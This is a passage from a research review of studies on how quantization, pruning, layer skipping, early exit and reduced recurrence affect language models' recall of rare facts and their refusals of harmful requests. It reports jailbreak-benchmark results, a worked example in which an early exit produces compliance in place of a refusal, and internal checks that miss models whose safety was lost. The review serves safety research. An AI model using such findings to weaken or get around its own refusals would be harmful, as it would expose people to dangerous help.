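Shifts at 4 bits were small except with a fourth quantization method, AQLM, which produced a shift of +22.0 for rare facts on Llama.

Rare facts also survived layer removal better than common ones. ShortGPT deletes the layers with the lowest Block Influence. When it deleted 5% of Llama's layers, the model lost 19.1% of its correct answers about rare subjects and 38% to 40% of those about middling and common ones. The gap in retention was widest, at 42 to 53 points depending on the model, when ShortGPT deleted 10% to 15% of the layers. It narrowed at 25%, where Llama lost nearly all its accuracy in every group. Neither layer-removal method that Wu and colleagues compared deleted the last layer, so the experiment does not test what happens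 when the computation stops early.

The pattern was much weaker on Head-to-Tail. Rare facts were still retained better than common ones in 82 of 105 combinations, but the largest gaps under ShortGPT were only 16 to 24 points, and common facts fell below the model's overall retention in only 49 combinations. The higher retention of rare facts on PopQA evidently depends on how the questions were chosen.

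### Guesses and selection

Lucky guesses could account for part of the advantage. A model that has never heard of a village may still name the right country, and compression need not affect that guess. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers in a group and guesses correctly on 10% of the rest. Its accuracy is

k + 0.1(1 − k) = 0.1 + 0.9k.

If a model knows half the common facts and a tenth of the rare ones, and guesses correctly 10% of the time on the rest, it scores 55% and 19%. If compression then erases 30% of its knowledge in each group, the scores fall to 41.5% and 16.3%. Retention, the new score divided by the old one, is 0.75 for common facts and 0.86 for rare ones, even though both groups lost the same share of knowledge. Very strong compression also removes the points from guessing, because the model stops giving sensible answers.

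Retention also counts answers that become correct after compression. It can be written as

r(g) = 1 − L(g) + G(g),

where L(g) is the number of correct answers lost and G(g) the number gained, each divided by the number originally correct. On Head-to-Tail, rare facts had the higher retention in 82 combinations, but common facts had the higher loss rate in only 48. In about a third of the combinations, then, the rare group lost at least as large a share of its correct answers and came out ahead only because of new ones. Compression adds no knowledge, so the new answers are probably guesses or borderline cases. Gains explain less on PopQA, where common facts had the higher loss rate in 93 of 105 combinations.

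Selection bias is harder to rule out. Page views measure how many people look up a subject, not how often the pretraining text states a fact about it. The few rare questions that a model answers correctly may concern facts that the text repeats often. The test would then compare a few well-learned rare facts with a broad mix of common ones, some of them barely learned. A fairer test would match rare and common facts by the original model's confidence in its answers.

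### Experiments in which rare knowledge goes first

The clearest support for P3 comes from small models under heavy quantization. *Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, 2026) tested 27 quantized models on 429 rare English words, asking each model to define every word and, separately, to use it in a sentence. At about 2.6 bits per weight, the usable models with fewer than two billion weights lost 20% to 67% of the definitions they had given correctly before quantization. All eight small models tested on 100 common words as well lost more of the rare words than the common ones, and the difference was significant in six. Most models above about three billion weights kept their definitions, and one popular 4-bit format did no clear damage in any model with at least a billion weights.

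In one example, a model with about one billion weights correctly defined "dirge" as a mournful song at full precision. After quantization, it responded that "dirge" was not a recognised English word, but still used it fluently in a sentence about taking a dirge through Europe. A model could lose the meaning of a poison's name in the same way and still write about the substance, which could matter for refusals.

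Singh and colleagues argue that their results do not conflict with those of Wu and colleagues, who tested larger models, because Singh and colleagues also found little damage in models of that size. Size cannot fully explain the difference, because pruning severely damaged the larger models and rare facts still kept more of their accuracy than common ones.

The measure of rarity also matters. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, rounded the activations of four models to 4 bits and looked only at questions that each model had originally answered correctly. The models were six to eight times as likely to lose a fact that none of the other three knew as one that all of them knew. Losses outnumbered gains by three to seventeen times, so new correct guesses cannot have hidden much of the damage. Random noise of the same size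 removed the same kind of fact, which suggests that rare facts are vulnerable to disturbance in general, not to rounding in particular. However, a fact may be known to only one model because the question is ambiguous or awkwardly worded, not because the fact is rare.

Two studies examined models that keep part of their knowledge in a large lookup table. In *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), reading a DeepSeek model's table at 1-bit precision lowered PopQA accuracy by 6.24 points on the least popular quarter of subjects and by 1.51 points on the most popular quarter. A Qwen model lost the most accuracy on the second least popular quarter. *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits* (2026) also considered only questions that the original Qwen model had answered correctly, and found that compressing the table caused more errors on less popular subjects. So restricting the comparison to correct answers does not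 always make rare facts look more resistant to compression. Ordinary models have no such table, so these results may not apply to them.

*ACE-Compression* (2026) compared compressed models' results on two Chinese-language tests and found that the models usually retained broad academic knowledge better than specialised knowledge about particular characters. The gap was modest under quantization and wider under pruning. The two tests differ in more than rarity, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison within one test would be.

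### Which inputs break, and whether late layers are to blame

The experiments so far bear on the half of P3 that concerns the tail. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, examined both halves. They quantized the weights of four models, with seven to 70 billion weights, to 3 or 4 bits, and measured the damage to each of 10,000 web documents as

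e(x) = NLL(x, quantized) − NLL(x, original).

NLL is the average of −log p over the document's tokens, where p is the probability the model gives to the actual next token. Different quantization methods damaged largely the same documents, with an average correlation of 0.82.

One 3-bit method did more damage on the documents that Llama3-70B originally predicted best, where the average error was 0.67, than on those it predicted worst, where it was 0.14. Text that is hard to predict isn't necessarily about a rare topic, though, and the model may have partly memorised very predictable text. On PopQA, 3-bit versions of a 12-billion-weight Mistral model lost the most accuracy on subjects of medium to fairly high popularity, and the least on the most and least popular subjects. Accuracy on the least popular subjects was already low before compression, so it could not fall much.

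Chang and colleagues trace the damage to the way a layer rescales its input. Badly damaged documents tend to have fewer extreme values in the residual stream. For example, dividing the vectors (10, 1, 1) and (2, 1, 1) by their root-mean-square sizes turns the entries of 1 into about 0.17 and 0.71, respectively. The model's learned scaling then tends to shrink the extreme entry, so the second vector reaches the feed-forward part with larger values overall. Those values multiply the rounding errors in the weights, and the errors build up from layer to layer.

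Late layers matter in this account because, in the Mistral model, predictions for the badly damaged documents improved sharply only from about layer 36 of 40, so they depended on the residual stream staying accurate until then. But restoring the weights of the last seven layers to 16 bits lowered perplexity (the exponential of the average NLL) on these documents only from 8.67 to 8.05, compared with 5.60 for the original model. Restoring 18% of the layers thus closed about 20% of the gap, roughly what one would expect if the late layers' weights contributed no more to the damage than those of other layers.

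Compression did the most damage on the documents that relied most on late layers, as the first half of P3 would suggest, but these were not the long-tail documents. The hypothesis is that rarity leads to early failure through reliance on late computation, so it requires the rare cases to be the ones that rely on late layers.

### Does damage grow with model size?

Developers often test a compression method on a small model before applying it to a large one. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) found a reason to be cautious about this. They gave Pythia models sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Certain attention heads retrieve the right name, and the researchers quantized these heads to 4 bits. They then compared D, the support for the right name that the heads directly lost, with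 H, the fall in that name's final lead over the wrong one.

The ratio H/D rose from 0.55 in the model with 410 million weights to 0.91 in the one with 12 billion, though not steadily in between. Smaller models compensated better for weakened retrieval because they contain heads that normally suppress the predicted name, and these heads suppressed it less when retrieval weakened. In the largest model, such heads had little effect to begin with, so a reduction in their suppression could compensate less.

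This does not contradict the finding that larger models keep more definitions. H/D measures how much of a given amount of damage reaches the output, and the same compression may damage a large model less. The task also involves copying a name from the sentence, not recalling a rare fact. In a related test that switched heads off, the largest model's lead fell by only about 0.38 from 4.3, which would rarely change its answer. *Linger and Lose* (2026) found that larger models retained a smaller share of their factual capacity, but its models were tiny and trained at very low precision from the start.

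### What remains of P3

The evidence does not support P3 as a general rule. Rare knowledge seems to be lost first in models below about two billion weights when they are compressed to under 3 bits, and probably also when activations are rounded to 4 bits. In models of eight or nine billion weights, ordinary 4-bit weight quantization affects rare and common facts about equally. After pruning, models of this size usually keep a larger share of their accuracy on rare facts than on common ones, although guesses and selection inflate that advantage. The evidence that late weights are especially fragile is even weaker.

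How close a decision was before compression may predict damage better than rarity does. Across 50 quantized models, *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* found that uncertain responses were 3 to 11 times more likely to change than confident ones. That study measured social bias, but the same tendency would explain why compression damages rare facts more in some experiments than in others, depending on the original model's confidence in those facts. For refusals, the corresponding quantity is the refusal margin.

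Popular and obscure entities are also an imperfect stand-in for common and rare harms. PopQA requires an exact answer, whereas a model can refuse a request about an obscure poison knowing only that the substance is dangerous, and that coarser knowledge may survive compression when the details do not. But the model still has to connect the name with the danger and the danger with the request, and compression seems to damage multi-step inference more than recall of single facts. *UniComp* (2026) reports that pruned Llama-3.1-8B retained 84% of its score on knowledge tests but only 40% on reasoning tests.

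Even where compression affects rare and common knowledge equally, a compressed model will recognise fewer rare dangers than common ones, because the original did too. It may also show no sign of what it has lost. Wu and colleagues found that after 4-bit quantization with GPTQ, Llama's median confidence in its newly wrong answers about rare subjects was still 0.50.

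## Refusal when layers are skipped or removed

Even if compression spares rare facts, it could still remove refusals of rare harms, because refusing also requires the model to use those facts. The most direct test of whether refusal depends on depth is to leave out layers and count the harmful requests the model then answers. In one widely used model, skipping layers in the second half removed many refusals but left most general ability intact. In ordinary models with whole layers permanently removed, mathematical ability collapsed before refusal did.

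### How a confident guess can end the computation too soon

An early-exit model needs a rule for when to stop. Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, use a common one. After each layer ℓ, the output head gives a probability p(ℓ, k) to each possible answer k. The model's confidence at that layer is the largest of these probabilities:

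C(ℓ) = maxₖ p(ℓ, k).

If C(ℓ) reaches a chosen threshold λ, the model gives its most likely answer and skips the remaining layers. Otherwise it runs the next layer and checks again. If C(ℓ) never reaches λ, the model uses the last layer's answer.

In a written reply, the same check can run for every token. Suppose that λ is 0.80 and that a 32-layer model is choosing the first word of its reply to a harmful request. With invented figures:

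| Layer | Probability of "Sure" | Probability of "I" | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.45 | 0.20 | continues |
| 16 | 0.83 | 0.10 | stops and writes "Sure" |
| 24 | 0.40 | 0.55 | never reached |
| 32 | 0.04 | 0.93 | never reached |

If the model had run all its layers, it would have begun with "I", as in "I can't help with that". Because safety training mainly affects the first few tokens, the model may well fail to refuse after a wrong first word. A threshold of 0.85 would have prevented this error but made the model run more layers on other tokens.

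The rule works only if a layer's confidence is a good guide to whether its answer is right. Wynn and colleagues found that the early layers of their Llama models were often confident in wrong answers. When they let the models exit at any layer, every threshold that saved computation also hurt accuracy, so they allowed exits only from layer 16 of 32 onward. *Beyond Greedy Exits* (2025) tested BERT-large, an older 24-layer language model, on a task with two possible answers. At layer 4, the model gave the wrong answer a probability above 0.7 on about 12% of the examples. *Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models* (2024) reports the same problem in image classifiers.

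Overconfidence is not universal. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) found that, across languages, confidence at some middle layers predicted whether the model's final answer was right better than confidence at the last layer did. Early exit can also improve accuracy. When Wynn and colleagues gave models examples with wrong labels, the models were often more accurate if they stopped before the later layers, where the wrong labels took effect. Their tasks were classification and question answering, so this result is weak evidence about refusal.

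Wynn and colleagues choose λ to keep the average loss, compared with the same model's answers without the doubtful context, below a tolerance such as 0.05. This method could also miss failures on a rare harm, because they barely change the average. Wynn and colleagues list rare but high-stakes safety violations as a subject for future work.

In recent models, early exit may not save enough computation to be worth using. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, tested an idealised rule that is given in advance how closely each layer's output scores match those of the last layer. They measured the largest share of layers that could be skipped without lowering accuracy by more than five points. On a test of general knowledge, Llama2-7B could skip 4.69% of its layers, but Llama3-8B only 0.18%, or about one layer for every 17 tokens. Instruction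 tuning also made a model's intermediate output scores match its final ones at a later layer. The late layers of such models therefore seem necessary for almost everything, and an exit early enough to disrupt refusal would probably disrupt much else.

Developers can avoid the problem by using early exits only to draft tokens. In LayerSkip, Elhoushi and colleagues train a model to predict better at early layers, use those layers to draft several tokens, and then run the remaining layers to check and correct the draft. Because the full model checks every token, its refusals should stay intact.

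### What layer skipping did to Llama's refusals

Li and Harris compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct with two layer-skipping versions of it. FlexiDepth can skip whole layers from 17 to 32, while DiffSkip skips only the feed-forward parts of layers. They also tested their own system, SafeDepth, along with ShortGPT and LaCo, which permanently reduce the model from 32 layers to 24 by deleting or merging layers. An automated judge, WildGuard, scored the replies.

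The table gives unsafe-response rates on five sets of harmful requests. The last column gives false refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound alarming. A jailbreak is wording meant to get around a model's refusals.

| Model | WildJailbreak | HarmBench, plain | HarmBench with jailbreaks | JailbreakBench attacks | StrongREJECT | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Llama | 8.33% | 3.77% | 9.00% | 4.50% | 0.32% | 4.40% |
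| FlexiDepth | 41.67% | 11.95% | 55.44% | 41.00% | 1.60% | 12.00% |
| DiffSkip | 31.25% | 11.95% | 45.56% | 34.50% | 2.24% | 12.00% |
| SafeDepth | 30.21% | 5.72% | 25.25% | 21.00% | 0.92% | 4.00% |
| ShortGPT | 60.42% | 70.44% | 87.00% | 65.50% | 73.16% | 76.80% |
| LaCo | 41.67% | 20.75% | 62.94% | 43.50% | 25.88% | 46.40% |

FlexiDepth is the clearest case of a model that lost refusals but otherwise still worked. It scored 65.66% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 70.36% for the full model, and its general knowledge score fell by less than two points. DiffSkip is a less clear example because, although it also kept most of its accuracy, about 92% of its replies on WildJailbreak got stuck in repetition.

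The difference between ability and refusal likely arises because FlexiDepth trains its router to save computation while preserving the quality of ordinary text. That training does not specifically reward keeping a layer that matters mainly for refusing.

Refusal weakened much more on requests with jailbreaks than on plain ones. On HarmBench, FlexiDepth's unsafe-response rate exceeded the full model's by about 8 points on plain requests and 46 points on requests with jailbreaks. This would be expected if jailbreaks reduce the model's refusal margin, so that a modest disturbance is enough to make it comply. Requests involving rare harms might also have a small margin, but these benchmarks were not designed to test that.

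On WildJailbreak, part of the change was a general shift towards compliance. The full model refused 21.88% of the harmless requests, while FlexiDepth refused only 5.47%. On XSTest, however, FlexiDepth refused more harmless questions than the full model. Skipping layers therefore made the model worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, not simply more willing to answer.

Few services currently have much reason to use a system that skips layers. *vSkipper* (2026) reports that FlexiDepth skips 8 of 32 layers on average, yet generates text 21.0% more slowly than the full model when it handles one request at a time. Standard serving software is designed for models in which every token passes through every layer. *vSkipper* attempts to remove this obstacle, and success would make the safety problem more pressing.

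#### Reading the request and writing the reply

Li and Harris next made FlexiDepth run all its layers in only one phase of inference.

| Phase in which every layer runs | WildJailbreak, unsafe | HarmBench, unsafe | XSTest, false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 41.67% | 11.9% | 12.0% |
| Prompt processing | 9.6% | 5.0% | 27.6% |
| Decoding | 36.4% | 13.2% | 4.8% |
| Both | 7.6% | 5.0% | 7.2% |

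Running every layer during both prompt processing and generation brought the unsafe-response rate close to the full model's, which confirms that skipping caused most of the damage. Running every layer only during prompt processing achieved nearly all of this improvement, but the model then refused more than a quarter of the harmless XSTest questions. Running every layer in both phases avoided most of these false refusals.

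The WildJailbreak rates seem to come from different numbers of requests. The starting rate of 41.67% is 40 out of 96, but 9.6%, 36.4% and 7.6% are impossible with 96 requests and possible with 250. The comparison between the two phases is therefore more reliable than the exact size of the improvement over ordinary FlexiDepth.

Prompt processing may matter so much for at least two reasons. First, the model predicts the first word of its reply from the vector at the last token of the prompt, so if the prompt is fully processed, every layer contributes to that word. Second, attention keeps information about each prompt token at each layer, and the model uses it throughout the reply. If the model skips layers while processing the prompt, this information comes from incompletely processed vectors, and extra computation during decoding cannot repair it.

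#### Restoring one layer at a time

To find out which layers mattered, Li and Harris restored a single layer between 17 and 32 and left FlexiDepth's other choices to its router. On the WildJailbreak requests they used for this test, FlexiDepth started with an unsafe-response rate of 50.0%. Restoring one layer during prompt processing gave these results:

| Layer restored | Unsafe-response rate |
|---|---|
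| 18 | 21.9% |
| 20 | 21.9% |
| 23 | 46.9% |
| 32 | 50.0% |

Restoring layer 18 only during decoding made no difference. Running some layers increased the unsafe-response rate, so safety did not depend simply on how much computation the model did.

These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 32 requests, with 16 unsafe replies at the start and 7 after layer 18 or 20 was restored. That drop is large, but testing 16 layers at three settings each makes 48 comparisons on the same requests, and the largest drops among so many would probably be smaller in a new sample. The effect of restoring a layer also depends on how often FlexiDepth had been skipping it. If the router already ran layer 32 for most tokens, restoring it would have changed little.

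#### Harm recognised but not refused

A separate test suggests that many of the failures occurred after the model had represented the request as harmful. Li and Harris trained a simple classifier at each layer to separate harmful from harmless requests, using the model's vector at the last prompt token. At layer 16, just before FlexiDepth starts skipping, the classifier's AUROC was 0.946. AUROC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen harmful request a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Of 200 harmful requests, 62 scored as harmful at layer 20 and still received a harmful answer.

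In rare cases, skipping one later layer reversed a refusal. In one example, the model refused to write a fake news report about a government disaster when layer 21 ran during prompt processing, but wrote it when that layer was skipped. The classifier at layer 16 strongly identified the request as harmful in both runs. Among the cases where two judges agreed, skipping a single later layer turned six refusals into harmful answers and left 170 unchanged. A typical refusal in this model can therefore withstand skipping one late layer, and FlexiDepth's much higher failure rate is probably due to the combined effect of several skips.

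### Training a router to keep refusals

Li and Harris designed SafeDepth to save computation while losing fewer refusals. It leaves the original Llama weights unchanged and trains only the router and the adapters, in three steps.

1. Each adapter learns to approximate the output of the layer it replaces.
2. The router and adapters learn together to skip as much as possible while the model's predictions stay close to those of the full model.
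3. The system looks for requests that now receive unsafe answers. It reverses the router's decision at one layer for the whole prompt and generates the answer again. If the answer becomes safe, it repeats the test on single tokens to find out which decisions mattered. The router then learns to prefer the successful changes, and harmless requests serve as a check against new false refusals.

The changes can go in either direction, because skipping a layer sometimes makes an answer safer. After the safety step, the unsafe-response rate on WildJailbreak fell from 46.80% to 30.21%, and the false-refusal rate on XSTest fell from 15.20% to 4.00%, although the two WildJailbreak rates again appear to come from different numbers of requests.

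SafeDepth was safer than FlexiDepth on all five sets of harmful requests, but much less safe than the full model. On the three sets with jailbreaks, it closed between a third and two-thirds of the gap between FlexiDepth and the full model. The evidence is weakest on WildJailbreak, where the rates correspond to 29 unsafe replies out of 96 for SafeDepth, 30 for DiffSkip and 40 for FlexiDepth. The result on HarmBench with jailbreaks is more convincing, with 25.25% unsafe replies for SafeDepth and 55.44% for FlexiDepth.

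How much computation SafeDepth saves also depends on what users ask. It needed 29.7% less computation than the full model on GSM8K, but about 35% more on WildJailbreak, because its replies there were twice as long on average and a refusal is usually much shorter than a harmful answer. It also scored 8 points lower than the full model on general knowledge.

The safety step is limited for rare harms because the router learns only from failures on the training requests. Like the original refusal training, it has to generalise to any harm those requests leave out.

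### Lost refusals or a broken model?

The results for ShortGPT and LaCo look even worse than those for FlexiDepth, but they are much harder to interpret because the models lost much of their general ability as well as their safety training. With a quarter of its layers gone, Llama solved only 2% to 3% of the GSM8K problems and none of the problems in two programming tests. At least 88% of its replies to WildJailbreak got stuck in repetition. The ShortGPT version also refused 76.80% of the harmless XSTest questions.

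Their unsafe-response rates may also overstate how much help they could give. Azizi, Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, found that badly damaged models often write on-topic text that contains no refusal but nothing useful either. A judge that checks only the topic can mark such text as harmful help. Azizi and colleagues therefore discarded replies in which more than 25% of the three-word sequences had already appeared, or more than 2% of neighbouring word pairs were the same word twice. Li and Harris reported how often replies got stuck in loops but did not exclude those replies from the safety scores.

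To separate a loss of refusal from general collapse, one has to remove so little that the model still works. Azizi and colleagues did this with two ordinary models. They measured refusal by the refusal gap,

D = (share of harmful requests refused) − (share of harmless requests refused),

which is zero both for a model that refuses everything and for one that refuses nothing. With two of its 28 layers removed, Qwen3-1.7B kept 62.5% of its accuracy on GSM8K and 89.4% of its refusal gap. The difference of 27 points had a 95% interval of 8 to 47. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct showed a similar difference after losing one layer.

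In these models, refusal held up better than mathematical ability when layers were lost. That counts against any general claim that refusals fail first. But the comparison is a weak test of how robust refusal is, because mathematical ability is one of the first to fail when a model loses layers.

### Four small models before and after healing

Dhoka and colleagues compared refusal with five other abilities in four models of 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights. They tested refusal on 100 unsafe and 100 harmless XSTest requests. Their safety score averages the share of unsafe requests refused and the share of harmless requests answered. A model that never refuses would score 0.5, so the last column below shows how much of the score above 0.5 remained after pruning. The other two columns show the share of the original score that remained.

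| Model | Layers removed | Function calling | Mathematics | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 of 16 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7 of 28 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 4 of 24 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 2 of 16 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.64 |

Function calling (producing a correctly formatted request to another program) and mathematics collapsed in all four models. Refusal declined less, but still seriously. The unpruned models refused 66% to 97% of unsafe requests, and the pruned ones refused 29% to 51%.

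Dhoka and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if its first 300 characters contained one of 27 typical phrases. They did not judge whether the other replies were harmful, so some of the pruned models' other replies may have been indirect refusals or useless answers rather than harmful help. In a check of 240 replies, the method's labels matched a human reader's 92% of the time and slightly undercounted refusals.

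Healing restored much of what the model lost in pruning, but how often it refused requests afterward depended on the training text. The unpruned Qwen model was very cautious, refusing 97% of unsafe requests and 51% of harmless ones. One healing run split its text evenly among six kinds of data, including safety examples, and largely restored this caution. Another run used an automatic plan that assigned no text to safety, and the resulting model refused 50% of unsafe requests and 6% of harmless ones.

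The average score barely reflects this change. It is (97 + 49)/2 = 73% for the unpruned model and (50 + 94)/2 = 72% for the model healed without safety data. A developer who looked only at the average would conclude that healing had restored the model's safety, even though the healed model refused about half as many unsafe requests as the unpruned one. Which model is preferable depends on the use, but the lost refusals could easily include those for rare but serious harms.

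### Models that run the same layers several times

Refusal failed much earlier in a less common type of model. A recurrent-depth model applies one block of layers several times, feeding the output of each pass, or loop, back in as input. The operator can save computation by running fewer loops, without changing any weights. Azizi and colleagues tested models from two such families, mainly Ouro, whose developers trained it with four loops. These are the results for Ouro-1.4B-Thinking:

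| Loops | GSM8K accuracy | Harmful requests answered | Refusal gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 77.5% | 3.8% | 0.827 |
| 3 | 79.2% | 5.4% | 0.785 |
| 2 | 69.2% | 20.5% | 0.644 |
| 1 | 30.8% | 62.2% | 0.133 |

With two loops, the model kept 89% of its accuracy but gave harmful help about five times as often. Broken text cannot explain the increase, since 99% of the model's replies to harmful requests passed the quality filter. A larger Ouro model hardly changed at two loops, but at one loop it answered 34.4% of harmful requests, up from 3.5%.

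A classifier applied to Ouro-1.4B-Thinking after one loop separated harmful from harmless requests almost as well as after all four, with an AUROC of 0.967 compared with 0.986. The refusal direction took longer to settle, and after one loop its cosine similarity to the full-depth direction was only 0.486. Adding the full-depth direction to the one-loop model raised its refusals of harmful requests from 32% to 91%, but also raised its refusals of harmless ones from 49% to 69%. In the two other models tested, the same change raised both kinds of refusal by similar amounts, so it did not restore their ability to distinguish harmful from harmless requests.

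The models' own early-exit rules offered no protection. At its earliest-exiting setting, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking ran an average of 2.44 loops on harmful requests and 2.40 on harmless ones. Azizi and colleagues also tested a hypothetical rule that always chose the lowest successful depth for each request. For Ouro-1.4B, this gave a refusal gap of 0.896 with an average of 1.52 loops, better than the 0.737 at full depth. Part of that advantage is automatic, because the rule succeeds if any of four depths produces the right behaviour. A rule based only on whether a request was harmful did far worse, so requests seem to differ in the depth they need for reasons other than harmfulness. Rarity might be one reason, but the researchers did not examine it.

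Changing the training worked better. Azizi and colleagues trained two versions of Ouro-1.4B on the same refusal examples, one always on the output of the last loop and the other on the output of a loop picked at random for each example. When run for a single loop, both versions gave harmful help on less than 1% of harmful requests, but the last-loop version refused 86.5% of harmless requests, while the random-loop version refused 58.5%. Random-loop training left accuracy at full depth unchanged. A model that refuses more than half of harmless requests is not much use, so the method is more promising at two loops, where the false-refusal rate was 27.5%.

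These results do not carry over directly to ordinary models, which apply different weights at each layer. With two loops, Ouro still uses all its weights, but fewer times, whereas an ordinary model with half its layers has lost weights that are not repeated elsewhere. That may explain why Ouro remained competent enough to give harmful help when the pruned Qwen models did not.

### Early exit from an image encoder

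Some assistants accept pictures as well as text. A separate network, the image encoder, turns the picture into vectors, which the language model processes together with the user's words. LLaVA-1.5's developers trained it with vectors from the encoder's second-to-last layer. In *Layer-wise Alignment*, Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues (2025) also took vectors from other layers, and paired harmful written requests with harmless pictures. The table groups the encoder's 24 layers into thirds and shows unsafe-response rates on two sets of requests, along with accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures.

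| Exit layers | Unsafe, 100 custom prompts | Unsafe, AdvBench requests | Accuracy on picture questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 75.38% | 83.33% | 24.80% |
| 9–16 | 70.00% | 53.53% | 47.25% |
| 17–24 | 48.50% | 51.20% | 74.14% |

Earlier exits made the model less safe, but also much worse at understanding pictures. The judge also counted some replies as unsafe when the model merely said it could make a weapon, without explaining how. The custom prompts combined ten requests with ten pictures, so they amount to far fewer than 100 independent tests.

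Refusals failed even though the language model still ran all its layers and the change did not affect the text, which contained the harmful request. Bachu and colleagues attribute this to unfamiliar input, since the language model was never trained on vectors from the encoder's intermediate layers. In support of this, further safety training on those vectors lowered the unsafe-response rates on the custom prompts to between 21% and 48%.

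The same explanation could apply when a language model skips its own layers. A later layer then receives vectors unlike those it received in training, and this mismatch might make refusal fail even if the skipped layer did nothing specific to refusal. In that case, the damage to refusal would depend on how unusual the vectors were, not on how late a layer the model needed to recognize the harmful concept.

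### What these experiments say about late layers and rare harms

FlexiDepth skips only layers 17 to 32, so its failures show that Llama's refusals depend on computation in the second half of the model. The single-layer test points to layers just past the middle, since the two that were most effective to restore lie 56% and 63% of the way through the stack, and restoring the last layer had no effect. This roughly agrees with the experiments that removed or transplanted refusal weights, in which the critical ranges ended before the last quarter of the layers. Neither kind of experiment supports the version of the hypothesis in which refusals of rare harms depend on the very last layers.

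FlexiDepth's results also cast doubt on the unstated premise that refusals of common harms do not depend on late layers. When a jailbreak was added, it answered many requests from general-purpose benchmarks, which tend to focus on familiar harms. Refusals of rare harms might still fail first, when fewer layers are skipped.

The main results of these studies don't separate refusals by how rare the harm is, or even by its category. Li and Harris report one rate for each benchmark. Azizi and colleagues combine requests from three collections, and Bachu and colleagues do not separate the 16 policy areas that one of their collections covers. Dhoka and colleagues have published their models' results on each request, so anyone could sort the lost refusals by topic. But with only 100 unsafe requests per model, very few would concern any one rare harm.

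## Refusal after quantization and weight pruning

Quantization and weight pruning leave every layer in place, so they test how fragile refusals are when a model keeps its full depth. Audits of quantized models have reported results ranging from the loss of most refusals to a small increase in refusals. The results seem to depend on how strongly the original model tended to refuse each request and on the specific rounding errors that quantization introduced. Both factors could affect refusals of rare harms even if those refusals did not depend on late layers.

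The first large audits were fairly reassuring about quantization. In *Decoding Compressed Trust*, Hong and colleagues (2024) found that quantized models stayed much more trustworthy than pruned ones. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites the same audit for cases where 4-bit quantization preserved or improved trustworthiness. In *Beyond Perplexity*, another 2024 audit, Zhichao Xu and colleagues warned that perplexity is a poor guide to the safety of a compressed model, and later audits have strengthened that warning.

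### Lost refusals behind stable quality scores

In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) asked whether a developer can skip safety tests if a quantized model still writes well. The audit covered six models, each with up to about seven billion weights, in 51 combinations of model and number format. Six of the combinations were baselines with little or no compression. Most of the formats came from llama.cpp, and the rest were AWQ and GPTQ, two 4-bit methods that use sample text to limit the damage from rounding.

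Kadadekar called a combination a hidden danger if its quality score fell by no more than 2 points while its refusals of harmful requests fell by at least 10 points. Nine combinations met this definition, and a tenth narrowly missed the quality threshold. The quality score is BERTScore, which measures how closely a reply matches a reference text.

| Model | Format | Change in quality, points | Change in refusals, points |
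|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S | +0.98 | −13.64 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.39 | −12.27 |
| Mistral-7B | Q2_K | −2.12 | −11.36 |

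Seven of these ten cases used AWQ or GPTQ, although Kadadekar tested only 11 combinations with those methods. Q4_K_M, a llama.cpp format with about five bits per weight, never changed a model's refusal rate by more than 2.73 points, as scored by the main judge. Methods that store weights at similar precision can therefore affect refusal very differently.

The exact sizes of the losses are less certain than the pattern. Kadadekar counted refusals both by matching typical wording and with a judge model, and the two counts differed by as much as 65 points for one version of Mistral-7B. By the judge's count, the refusal rate never changed by more than 51.36 points for any GPTQ version, although the table lists a loss of 68.18. It never changed by more than 8.18 points for any Q3_K_S version, so the loss of 13.64 in the table would fall below the 10-point threshold. A second judge, Claude Sonnet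 4, agreed with the first on 89.9% of replies, and Kadadekar reports that using the second judge's labels left all ten classifications unchanged.

#### Could a look inside the model have caught the failures?

Kadadekar also found that measurements inside the models mostly could not identify the dangerous versions without any harmful requests being judged. The refusal direction in every quantized version tested had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the original, whether or not the model still refused. Changes in the model's uncertainty about its first token didn't distinguish dangerous versions from safe ones either. Neurons that responded differently to harmful and harmless requests had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons, but this was also true in the safe versions. These checks covered only 17 versions, including unquantized ones, so they could have missed a moderate relationship.

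The wording of refusals was more informative. Refusals fell most in the versions whose replies began opening in many different ways instead of with a few stock phrases. Kadadekar's warning score, built from four such features, flagged all ten cases and cleared 23 of the 45 quantized versions, but Kadadekar tuned it on the same models, so it might do worse on new ones.

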